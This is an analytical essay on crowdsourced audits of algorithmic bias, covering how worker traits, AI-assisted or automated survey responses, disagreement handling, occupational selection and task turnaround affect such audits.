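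After allowing for differences between the systems, stable differences between people explained 37% of the variance in ratings, with some participants rating everything as riskier than others did. The system being rated explained only about 11% of the total variance, so ratings depended more on the person than on the system. Jackson and colleagues interpret this stability as "principled subjectivity", meaning that people bring consistent values to an audit and adapt them to each case. Anxiety or a preference for the top of the scale could also make a person's ratings just as consistent. None of the five personal values they tested, such as benevolence and tradition, significantly predicted the ratings.

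A developer comparing two taggers can reduce this problem by having the same workers rate both. Each worker's general level of worry then affects both scores in the same way.

The researchers also compared the groups that participants thought a system might harm with lists the team had drawn up. Participants named at least one listed group 81.5% of the time, which is fairly easy when a list has three or four. Their recall, the share of listed groups they named, averaged only 51.6% per system. Recall also varied by group, from at least 86% for race and national origin to 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for being a parent. An auditor who relied on these participants to identify who might be harmed would often miss older people and parents.

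Precision, the share of named groups that were on the team's list, was lower because participants also named veterans, married people and sexual minorities, whom the team hadn't listed for any system. Jackson and colleagues count these answers as false positives and suggest people may have applied general rules of thumb. But a participant who worried about veterans and public housing may have thought of something the team had missed.

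Eric may have influenced these results. According to his profile, he works on housing insecurity, and housing allocation was one of the two systems for which every participant named a listed group. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that he could have steered people towards questions of social equity. The participants had also seen a video and a worked example, so the study supports the first premise only for people with a little preparation.

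Age, sex, income and minority status made no significant difference to the ratings. Jackson and colleagues conclude that public audits should concentrate on helping people deliberate rather than on recruiting a demographically representative crowd. If so, the diversity factors would matter less than Kyriakou and Otterbacher think. But the study's 107 participants were too few to rule out a difference. Minority participants' odds of giving a higher risk rating could plausibly have been between about 0.25 and 1.25 times those of other participants. A rating of overall risk is also a crude measure, because two groups could agree that a hiring tool is risky and still disagree about the tag "cleaner".

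### Workers who ask a chatbot

All of this assumes that workers write their own answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated responses in those conducted after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, than in earlier ones.

Suspected AI use depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025 for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. They suspected AI use if a participant repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted to getting help. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

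A much larger study suggests that such help is uncommon in ordinary work on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 of their Prolific submissions. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the study included only people who used ChatGPT every week.

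If the developer's 240 workers came from Prolific, two or three of them might use AI to help with the task at the rate Sehgal and colleagues found, or 19 at the rate Xu and Malkin found. If they came from Mechanical Turk, about 200 might use it. The Clarifai experiment used Mechanical Turk in 2019 or earlier, and an auditor who repeated it there now couldn't assume that 320 people had looked at the photographs.

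Avoiding questions that need written answers wouldn't stop workers from using AI. About half of the assisted submissions in the Prolific study included help with a choice, a rating or another fixed-format answer, which the platform's AI detector doesn't cover. Workers also faced little risk of rejection. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and clearly broke a rule against AI.

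Some participants may be AI agents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8% of quality checks in 6,000 trials. This shows that such agents are possible but not how often people use them, and two 2026 studies disagree on how often they do.

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms. They detected automation in 11% to 16% of participants on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. Most of the automated participants appeared to be old-fashioned scripts rather than modern AI. However, Prolific funded the study, employs the lead author and supplied the detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood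 objected that outsiders couldn't check the results because Prolific hadn't given them access to the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used different tests and found more suspicious participants. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The failure rate on Prolific was 6%, or about 4% after allowing for false alarms, which is still several times the other study's figure. Inattentive people may fail these tests more often than people supervised by a researcher, so the true rate of automation could well lie between the two estimates.

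Fraud by humans may matter more. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts that had a record of poor answers and that many researchers had taken for bots. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents used the Indian English name. Video interviews confirmed that they were people, many of whom spoke little English. If people like this joined an audit meant for Americans, they could fill its demographic quotas with false profiles.

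Chatbots easily answered Xu and Malkin's comprehension question, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the other workers. The suspected AI users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Researchers can therefore still treat failing such a check as good evidence of carelessness, but they can no longer treat passing as good evidence of care, because an AI agent can pass too. Lin (2026) argues in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that researchers can no longer assume careful, coherent answers are good data. Speed is not a reliable guide to care either. The suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although this difference could have been due to chance.

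Workers' written reasons have been the best evidence of reasoned judgment, but a chatbot can now write them too. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers mentioned more themes than human ones (a median of four, compared with one) but resembled each other more closely. Requests to delete the drone's data were also less common in the suspected AI answers (11.1%, compared with 29.6%). Similar wording in many workers' reasons is therefore a sign that some of them may have used a chatbot.

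Collecting several answers to the same question offers little protection when the answers come from AI models, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put the same legal questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

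Countermeasures have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but the difference from four in 50 could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked badly, as about 29% of participants there gave useless answers, such as replying "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. A careful auditor would record pasting, ask at the end about AI use while promising that the answer won't affect pay, and choose a platform with a better record. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) recommend a preliminary study to identify good participants for the main one.

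### Should an auditor remove disagreement?

Even honest, careful workers will disagree, and the auditor has to decide how to handle this. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how researchers' views of disagreement have changed. They traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label and treated disagreement as noise, to be removed by combining the answers. Later work found that disagreement about what a sentence implies persisted as more people answered, and that noise alone couldn't explain it. People's beliefs and identities also influence their answers to questions such as what counts as offensive.

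There are good reasons to remove at least some disagreement. People misread instructions and click the wrong button. If 1% of judgments of harmless tags were accidental objections, about a third of photographs with 40 judgments each would have at least one. A developer who treated every lone objection as a finding would investigate about 20 of the 60 photographs unnecessarily. The developer also has to make a single decision for each tag, either to show it to recruiters or to hide it. And a company could easily use disagreement as an excuse to change nothing, by saying that people differ.

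Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue the opposite in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. "Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself, and they argue that preserving variation in people's answers is valuable in itself because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two collections of opinions on AI answers, in which more than 30% of the items contained disagreement and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. In response to the point about decisions, they give the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and also records the dissenting opinions.

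The claim about intrinsic value is too broad for a bias audit. Some disagreement comes from people who defend a stereotype. A developer has no duty to let their views influence the result, but needs to know that these people exist. If a quarter of workers see "cleaner" as an accurate description of a Black woman, some recruiters probably will too, and that makes the tag more dangerous.

Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of disagreement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify variation as signal or noise in advance. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split variation into the difficulty of the item, the worker's own bias, passing circumstances and the fit between worker and item. Their model also tests whether one shared truth or a different truth for each person better describes a task. They found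 all four components in a set of judgments about what sentences imply.

The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses workers' backgrounds to remove answers that look careless while keeping disagreement that follows group lines. On artificial data with built-in group differences, it recovered the true answers better than traditional methods. But it needs to know the relevant groups. If nobody has recorded which workers have facial scars, two or three people who object to "scary" could look like noise.

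An auditor can do a simpler version of this by hand. In the first round of the tagger audit, four of the 40 workers objected to "cleaner", and all four were among the ten Black workers. If the four objections had been careless clicks spread at random among the 40, the chance that all four would come from Black workers would be 1 in 435. That is strong evidence when only one tag is checked, but an auditor who compares every group on all 60 photographs makes hundreds of comparisons and should expect an occasional coincidence of this size. Recruiting 30 more Black workers, 12 of whom objected, was therefore a better test than further analysis of the first 40.

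The overseers should remove careless workers before looking at any verdicts, using checks that don't depend on whether a worker objects to a tag. If they look at the verdicts first, they may find it easy to believe that the objectors weren't paying attention. After removing the careless workers, they can decide about the tag as a court would, and publish the count with the dissenters' reasons.

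## Choosing workers by occupation, expertise or experience

Removing careless workers leaves an auditor with the careful ones who happened to sign up. The third premise is that the auditor can do better by choosing workers for traits such as current occupation. Whether this is true depends on what the auditor wants from the workers.

Suppose a clinic uses a program to advise callers on what to do next, and it refers a woman with jaw pain and nausea to a dentist. Many lay workers would find that reasonable. A nurse has the domain knowledge to suspect a heart attack. A programmer has technical knowledge, and might guess that the program gives too much weight to the word "jaw". A woman whose doctor once sent her home with the same symptoms has lived experience, and may notice that the program's questions don't cover how the pain began. Somebody who has completed 5,000 microtasks may have none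 of this knowledge or experience, but is skilled at microtasks, and so reads instructions quickly and rarely clicks the wrong button.

Occupation is a rough proxy for domain knowledge, technical knowledge and some kinds of lived experience. For example, a filter for current nurses would exclude a nurse who retired last year and admit one who has only ever worked in an operating theatre.

No study appears to have tested selection by occupation in an algorithm audit, so the evidence for the premise is indirect. It is stronger for lived experience than for occupation. A proper test would give nurses and a general crowd the same items and instructions, then check which group's verdicts led to fewer harmful decisions.

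### Domain knowledge

The bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, comes closest to such a test. In December 2021, 329 Americans on Prolific rated how fair it would be for a program to use each of eight facts about a defendant, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also said whether they had a job or education in a field related to law or crime.

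About 25 of them did, and after allowing for other traits, their ratings were 0.09 points lower on average than everyone else's, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. The survey had only a 65% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation), so it could easily have missed a real one. The category was also very broad, covering both a practising lawyer and somebody who had once studied criminology.

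Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) compared lay and expert readers more directly in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes, from each of 14 political science studies and prepared a codebook of definitions and rules for answering it. All three were doctoral students trained in political science, and they classified 100 texts per study without conferring. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, about 11 for each version of the task, who applied the same codebooks to 20 of the texts.

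The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everybody agrees and 0 when people agree no more often than by chance. The students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61 on the seven questions where they agreed most and 0.28 on the other seven. Recent language models agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the students substantially less.

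This comparison can't separate knowledge from effort, so it isn't a clear reason to hire better-trained people. The students had prepared the codebooks and were working on their own paper, which gave them reasons to be careful that a paid stranger lacks. Nakamura and colleagues also asked five specialists to classify some of the texts about fiscal policy and climate security. They found no systematic sign that the specialists disagreed with the students more than the students disagreed among themselves. Specialist knowledge seems to have made little difference to applying a written rule.

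Workers' backgrounds should matter more when the instructions don't contain the answer, as with the caller's jaw pain. Jackson and colleagues compared lay people's ratings of how dangerous an algorithm is with those of academics, not with those of people who work in each field.

### Identity, experience and technical knowledge

Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, showed four sets of image search results to a much larger crowd of 2,179 Americans on Prolific. Three sets were known examples of bias, and the fourth showed only trees or flowers. Participants rated the harm of each set on a seven-point scale, then answered questions about their identity, experience of discrimination and knowledge of algorithms. The table gives the share of each group who rated the biased results as at least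 somewhat harmful.

| Participants | Male doctors or professors | Straight couples or weddings | White babies or white male CEOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalized sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other sexual orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalized race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

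The differences by gender and sexual orientation remained after the researchers controlled for participants' other traits. People who had experienced more everyday discrimination also gave higher ratings, as did people with friends or relatives of a marginalized gender or sexual orientation. But participants from marginalized races did not rate any of the results as more harmful than other participants, and rated the couples and weddings as slightly less harmful.

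A developer therefore can't assume that members of a group will object more strongly to bias against it. They could notice something in a real audit that others miss, as the Black workers did in the example of the tag "cleaner", but the study by Kingsley and colleagues gives no reason to count on it. A higher rating also isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the correct score for a page of male doctors.

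Familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference to the ratings. In the bail survey, having heard of COMPAS, the program on which the scenario was based, also made no significant difference, though only about 22 people had heard of it. Both measures are self-reported and neither tests programming skill, but there is no sign here that technical knowledge changes how people judge an output. A programmer is more useful for connecting the tagger to the audit software or working out why the tagger makes a mistake.

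Some participants judged the results on technical grounds. Kingsley and colleagues analyzed 108 explanations from people who had rated biased results as harmless. In 47 of them, the person considered the algorithm to be working properly if the pictures matched the search term. These people weren't necessarily engineers, but an auditor recruiting programmers would want to know whether they reason the same way.

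The researchers suggest recruiting "allies" from outside the affected groups, including people who are aware of bias in society, so that the affected groups don't have to do all the upsetting work. The evidence for choosing workers by awareness is weak, because participants who called themselves "not very aware" gave higher ratings than those who called themselves "very aware" for all three kinds of biased result. There is better evidence for choosing workers by their experience of discrimination.

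Experience seems to matter most when it is closely related to the decision under review. In the bail survey, the about 48 people who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points less fair than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanors 0.70 points less fair. Their ratings of the other six facts did not differ significantly, and jury service made no significant difference to any rating.

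This is the best evidence for selecting workers by experience, but it has limits. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested ten traits against eight facts, and in 80 tests about one would pass their 1% threshold by chance. People who attend a bail hearing may also already differ from people who don't, so the survey can't show that attending one changed anybody's mind. They suggest that a bail hearing mattered because it was the experience most closely related to the decision, and possibly a painful one.

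Lived experience can also help people find problems. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) gave 23 people an hour to look for harmful results in Google Images, then asked them to keep a diary for two weeks. The diaries contained 160 reports of possible harm, on subjects from body type to religion. Each person could earn $5 a report for up to six reports, so at least 22 reports were unpaid. Participants' own experiences of bias, and what they had heard about it from others, strongly influenced where they looked and how they interpreted what they found.

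These participants chose their own searches, which workers judging a fixed set of photographs can't do. People recruited for their life experience would therefore be most useful in the exploratory session before the main task.

People don't always notice stereotypes about their own group, especially flattering ones. In the crowd audit of AI agents by Alexander and colleagues, one participant defended a pattern by writing "us Conservatives are patient" and explained another by suggesting that liberals were lazy. The researchers recommend deliberately including the communities that an audit concerns, but an auditor should still ask their members for their reasons.

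### Skill at microtasks

People who hire crowd workers often select for a record of good microtask work. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who had posted AI-related tasks online, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Many required a minimum approval rating, the share of a worker's past tasks that other employers had accepted. One considered anything above 95% good, another required at least 98%, and a third required 99%. The required number of past tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000.

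Small differences between these rules can exclude capable people. If an employer unfairly rejected two of a worker's first 100 tasks, the worker's rating would be 98%, enough for two of those three employers but not the third.

Amazon sells access to workers with a Masters qualification, which it gives for a long record of good work. The employers interviewed disagreed about using them. One had calculated that Masters were cheaper despite the extra charge, because their results were so much better. Another stopped using them after reading in a forum that ordinary filters would find the same people. A third avoided them because they were an elite and the task needed a broad cross-section of workers. An employer who wants accurate outlines around cars in photographs might reasonably pay for Masters, but one who wants public opinion has to take seriously the objection that they are an elite.

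Experienced workers are also better at choosing tasks. Hanrahan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Expertise Involved in Deciding which HITs are Worth Doing*, examined 898 Mechanical Turk workers' reviews of employers, then asked novices and experts to rate examples of good and poor tasks. The two groups rated good tasks similarly but differed significantly on poor ones, whose quality the novices had trouble judging. An underpaid or confusing audit may therefore unintentionally lose experienced workers and keep novices.

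A record of past work doesn't show whether somebody will be good at a new kind of task, and Gadiraju (2017), in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, found that workers' ratings of their own competence are often flawed too. Gadiraju proposed selecting workers by how accurately they judge their own ability as well as by how well they perform, and reports that this method selected workers better than existing ones did. A developer could copy it by asking applicants to answer five practice questions and guess how many they got right. If two applicants each get two right, the one who guessed two is a better prospect than the one who guessed five, because the first knows when a question is too hard.

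### How a platform finds a nurse

Crowd platforms mostly learn about workers' lives by asking them. Prolific stores its members' answers to a long list of questions, and researchers can use them to filter participants when posting a study. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used such filters to find people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison. On Mechanical Turk, employers know very little about individual workers, so they either apply the platform's filters or write a screening task. Upwork, a site for freelancers, lets clients read a worker's portfolio before hiring. A portfolio is better evidence of an occupation than a self-reported answer, but reading 240 of them would make the work much less like a microtask audit.

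Profile answers have an advantage over a screening task because members usually give them before they know which studies will use them, whereas a task titled "Nurses wanted" shows workers which answer will qualify them. Both methods depend on what workers say about themselves, and when an occupation is rare, even a small rate of false claims can mean that many of the workers selected don't belong to it.

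Suppose a platform has 10,000 active workers and 2% of them, or 200, are nurses. All 200 say so. If 5% of the other 9,800 also say they are nurses, that adds 490 people. Some are lying to get the work, some clicked the wrong box, and some are care assistants who stretched the truth. The filter now finds 690 people, of whom only 29% are nurses:

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

The 5% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If only 1% of the others made a false claim, 67% of the selected workers would be genuine. For 90% to be genuine, fewer than about one in 440 of the others could make a false claim. The problem is much smaller for common occupations: if a fifth of all workers held the job and 5% of the rest falsely claimed it, 83% of those selected would be genuine.

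False claims also distort the audit's result. If 60% of real nurses would object to the clinic program's advice, compared with 20% of other people, a crowd that is 29% nurses would object about 32% of the time. The auditor would conclude that about a third of nurses object to the advice, when most of them do.

A knowledge test can help. If 90% of the nurses and 20% of the false claimants could answer a question about nursing, 180 nurses and 98 others would pass, so 65% of those who passed would be nurses. But if the false claimants asked a chatbot and 60% of them passed, only 38% would be nurses. The auditor would do better to list nursing among twenty other occupations without saying which one qualifies, and to ask workers their occupation again in different words at the end. The auditor can still pay workers who give two different answers, but should leave them out of the nurses' verdict.

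The employers whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed rarely selected workers this systematically. Many had only a vague idea of who did their tasks and assumed that the workers were "the general public". One who wanted Americans familiar with US news relied on a location filter. Another used location filters to find speakers of particular English dialects, despite knowing that workers can fake their location. A third posted tasks during office hours in the chosen countries, then guessed workers' ethnic backgrounds from their writing. The employers learned their methods mainly from colleagues, web searches, platform guides and YouTube, and only three had received explicit help from a platform.

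Some tests worked against the expertise they were supposed to find. Several employers distrusted fast answers and set the minimum time by how long the task took them or their colleagues, but someone who labels images all day could easily be faster. Rothschild and colleagues argue that such proxies vary between employers and haven't been shown to measure what they are supposed to. They recommend that employers disclose their criteria and pay for time spent on qualification tests, which most didn't do.

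Graduate students on a university course found most of the participants through personal networks and online forums, and the researchers kept 52 of the 87 interviews, so the sample doesn't represent all employers. The interviews still show that employers who say they selected workers for expertise may easily have just copied a threshold from a colleague.

### Specialists, lay workers and lessons

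Where a question has a right answer, an auditor can calculate whether specialists are worth the trouble. Suppose three nurses judge the clinic program's advice, and each is independently right 80% of the time. The probability that at least two of them are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

Under the same majority rule, five lay workers who are each right 70% of the time reach the right verdict 84% of the time. To match the three nurses, the auditor needs five lay workers if each is right 75% of the time, nine at 70%, and about 40 at 60%.

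At $12 an hour and a minute per judgment, nine lay workers cost $1.80 per item, so three nurses are cheaper if they accept less than $36 an hour. This comparison assumes that everyone hired as a nurse is one. If only 29% are, and the others are right 70% of the time, a panel of three is right about 82% of the time. The auditor would then have paid extra for specialists and got a slightly less accurate verdict than five lay workers would give.

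Specialists can share mistakes, just as lay workers can. Nurses who learned the same list of symptoms may all overlook the same unusual case.

Teaching workers a short lesson costs less than searching for specialists. Showing a three-minute video to the 240 workers in the tagger audit would add $144 to the $480 in wages. Jackson and colleagues required every participant to watch a video of that length, so their study can't show how much the video improved participants' judgment.

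The evidence for clearer instructions is stronger. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their harder questions, whether a text was about an adversary's domestic politics, adding sharper definitions and advice on mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The students were classifying the same texts a second time, with rules they had written themselves, so practice may explain part of the gain. But most of the recent language models, which had no such practice, also agreed more with the students under the new rules. Two small models did worse, possibly because the new rules were longer and more complicated. Auditors would therefore do well to test revised instructions on a few workers, since more detail may not always help.

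For judgments about bias, a checklist may be enough. Kingsley and colleagues found that some people looked only at race. One participant saw weddings of couples from different races, noticed that most couples were straight, and still called the results harmless. The researchers suggest giving people a list of kinds of bias, though they didn't test one. For the tagger, the list could include disability and age as well as sex and ethnicity. It would take a few seconds to read and wouldn't tell workers what to conclude.

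The auditor can also use a few experts alongside the crowd, as the framework suggests for medical systems, and use the crowd's answers to choose which items the experts see. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement about a text as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who answered yes. The measure is 0 when everybody agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. Crowd workers' disagreement was 0.10 higher on texts that had divided the students, so disagreement in a crowd is a reasonable sign that an item is difficult.

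The score alone isn't enough to decide which items the experts should see. The first vote on "cleaner" was 36 to 4, which gives a score of only 0.18, so the photograph would not have been near the top of the list. The developer should also send the experts any item on which groups of workers differ, and a few random items that nobody disputed. If two experts at $60 an hour each spent three minutes per photograph, reviewing 20 photographs would cost $120.

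Clear instructions, a short checklist and two experts whose credentials the developer has checked look like better value for the tagger than 240 workers from a chosen occupation. Filtering by occupation makes more sense for the clinic program, where nearly every item may need knowledge that a page of instructions can't supply. Even there, the developer would do better with 20 nurses from a professional association than with 200 from a crowd platform whose credentials are unchecked.

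### The public character of the audit

Selecting for expertise can defeat the purpose of a public audit. A crowd of nurses no longer approximates society, and a developer who wants only expert opinions could hire a consultancy. The people experts are supposed to serve may also object to things that experts accept. For example, callers may find an hour's wait for an answer intolerable even if nurses are used to it.

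Selecting workers by occupation also selects for traits the auditor didn't ask for. In the bail survey, political leaning was related to the ratings of seven of the eight facts. For the use of juvenile misdemeanors, ratings were 0.41 points higher with each step on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. If members of an occupation were on average two steps more conservative than the general crowd, their rating would be about 0.8 points higher for that reason alone, slightly more than the difference associated with having attended a bail hearing. However, political groups ranked the eight facts in almost the same order, so a politically lopsided crowd would be less of a problem if the auditor needed only a ranking.

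For some algorithms, the relevant public is the people in one occupation. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes a two-year audit of the algorithms that set pay and prices at Uber. Drivers and organisers supplied the concerns and hypotheses, and the audit used data that drivers obtained through their legal right to see a company's records about them. It found evidence of several harmful trends, and a campaign group has since used the findings in its organising and policy work.

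*FairFare* (2025) describes a tool, built with a labor organization, that lets rideshare drivers pool data on how much of each fare the company keeps. The results directly influenced the wording of a state transparency law. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory, which began in 2022, helps other groups of workers investigate the systems that manage them. Waag's *The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO)* emphasizes that workers who pool their own data can investigate these systems without the company's cooperation.

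The drivers belong in these audits because the algorithm decides what they earn, not because their occupation is a proxy for knowledge. A general crowd would have neither their records nor their stake in the result. This is a persuasive reply to the objection, but it justifies selecting drivers on democratic grounds, and the projects don't show that drivers judge better than other people. Drivers mainly contributed data and questions, and nobody compared their verdicts with a general crowd's. Passengers also have a legitimate interest in how Uber sets fares, because they pay them.

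By the same reasoning, the developer of the job-candidate system should select people who have recently applied for work rather than recruiters, the most obvious occupation to choose. Recruiters have relevant domain knowledge, but the tags may harm applicants, who come from every occupation or have no job. The developer should also ask a few recruiters what they would do if they saw the word "cleaner" under a candidate's face.

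## Whether the review stays fast

No matter who judges the tagger, the developer needs an answer before the contract is due. The fourth premise is that choosing workers by their traits does not slow microtask crowdsourcing. Speed can mean four things in an audit, and choosing workers this way affects some of them much more than others.

| Speed | What it measures | Example for the tagger |
|---|---|---|
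| Time per judgment | How long one worker takes over one item | 30 seconds |
| Throughput | How many judgments the whole crowd makes in an hour | 7,200, with 60 people working at once |
| Turnaround | Time from posting the first task to having a usable result | At least 36 minutes |
| Time to action | Time from the tagger first producing a harmful tag to somebody removing it | Often weeks or months |

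In this example with invented figures, the developer needs 4,320 judgments to compare two groups of photographs. At 30 seconds each, the judgments take 36 hours of work, or 36 minutes if 60 people work at once.

The premise is mostly right about time per judgment, but selecting workers lengthens the task if the developer has to ask about their traits. According to *Addressing Repetition in Crowdsourcing* (van Berkel, Schneiders and Jacobsen, 2022), workers have to give the same personal details in task after task, which takes time that the requester should pay for. One widely used personality questionnaire has 50 questions, which at five seconds each would add about four minutes to a ten-minute session of 20 photographs. The paper proposed a browser plug-in that would fill in stored answers, but it was only a concept.

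A quick judgment doesn't help an applicant if recruiters still see the tag "cleaner" for another six months. Oversight depends on how long it takes to act, and most of that time has little to do with how fast reviewers judge.

### When the eligible workers run out

Suppose the developer wants only people who work in recruitment, and they make up 2% of a platform's 5,000 active workers, or 100 people. To keep any one opinion from counting too much, the developer lets each person judge at most 20 photographs. Together they can supply at most 2,000 judgments, less than half of the 4,320.

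Each recruiter still takes 30 seconds per photograph. If all 100 started at once, they would finish in ten minutes, with a higher throughput than the 60 people in the first example, but the audit would stop without a usable result. Selection can therefore prevent the audit from finishing even when each task is as quick as before.

The most judgments that a selected crowd can supply is

active workers × share eligible × share who accept × limit per worker

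In the example, this is 5,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 20 = 2,000, which optimistically assumes that everybody accepts. If 40% accepted, the crowd would supply only 800.

The developer can change the other numbers, but each option has a drawback. If all 100 recruiters took part, a limit of 44 photographs each would be enough, and each person would work for 22 minutes. If only 40 took part, each would have to judge 108, which takes 54 minutes and is hardly a microtask. Collecting two judgments per photograph instead of five would also fit the pool, but there would be no majority when the two people disagreed. The developer could also wait for more recruiters, but if ten more became active on the platform each week, the audit would need about 12 extra weeks. A general crowd with the same limit of 20 photographs each would need 216 people, only about 4% of the platform's active workers.

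A platform's advertised size is a poor guide to how many eligible workers are available. Kucherbaev (2016) reports in *Quality Assurance Strategies in Microtask Crowdsourcing* that CrowdFlower (later FigureEight) had several million registered users, but only about 22,000 were active on a given day. If 2% of those active users were recruiters, the pool would be 440 people, enough for this audit if half of them accepted.

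The number of accounts can also overstate the number of people. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) describes "puppeteers" on Mechanical Turk, people who each control several worker accounts. It reports that 33% of the 558 accounts in one study were controlled this way, and perhaps as many as 56.4% of the 689 in a second. If a third of the recruiters' accounts were puppets, the pool of 100 might contain only about 70 people. The audit would appear to run on schedule, but several of the five judgments on a photograph could come from one person.

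### Waiting for somebody to start

Even when a platform has enough workers, they may not start right away. In *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017) analyzed 27 million microtasks from 2012 to 2016 on an unnamed commercial platform. For each type of task, they compared the time workers spent on it with the pickup time, which runs from the start of a batch until a worker begins a given task in it.

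The median task type took just under three minutes to do, but its pickup time was about 99 minutes. A fifth of the types had pickup times of more than about 15 hours, and a tenth had pickup times of over two days. Pickup time includes the time workers spend on earlier tasks in the same batch, so a long pickup time doesn't mean that nobody was working on the job. Still, with waits this long, cutting the time per judgment from 30 seconds to 20 would usually make little difference to the turnaround.

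Some features of a task went with much shorter or longer waits:

| Feature | Median pickup time without it | Median pickup time with it |
|---|---|---|
| A prominent example | 105 minutes | 23 minutes |
| An image | 131 minutes | 41 minutes |
| More than 31 items | 75 minutes | 136 minutes |

These are correlations. A requester who bothers to write an example may also pay better, and the data didn't include pay. Only 93 types of task had a prominent example, compared with 2,845 that didn't. Still, adding an example takes little effort, and workers who saw one also disagreed less. Long instructions made no significant difference to either the pickup time or the time on task, so the developer needn't cut them to save time.

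Tasks with a text box for written answers took a median of 286 seconds, compared with 119 for tasks without one. The developer of the tagger needs some written reasons, but could ask for them only when a worker objects.

Jain and colleagues think large batches wait longer because only a limited number of workers are available to do them in parallel. Filtering workers by occupation reduces that number further, so it should lengthen the wait, although Jain and colleagues didn't test this. A limit of 20 photographs per person could also slow the review. In busy weeks on this platform, the most active tenth of workers took on most of the extra work, and the limit would prevent that.

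Small jobs can start much sooner. When Kucherbaev posted receipts for transcription on CrowdFlower, workers began within ten seconds. Raising the pay from one cent to as much as 25 cents didn't make them start earlier, probably because they were already so quick. A developer who has too few recruiters on a platform can't count on higher pay to speed things up, though it may persuade more of them to accept. Volunteers would probably be slower than paid workers. *The Dark Side of Recruitment in Crowdsourcing* (Xie, Maddalena and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 comparison in which unpaid workers gave very similar results to paid ones but took longer to finish.

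### Abandoned and hoarded tasks

Work on CrowdFlower came in bursts about every 30 minutes. Kucherbaev traced these to workers who had closed a task's browser tab without pressing the button to give up the task. The platform kept the task reserved for them for half an hour before offering it to anyone else.

A few such workers can delay a whole audit. If the developer divides the 4,320 judgments into 216 tasks of 20 photographs, and workers abandon 5% of them, about 11 tasks return to the platform half an hour after somebody took them. There is a 43% chance that somebody abandons at least one of those 11 again, which would add another half hour. An audit with 36 minutes of work could easily take twice as long.

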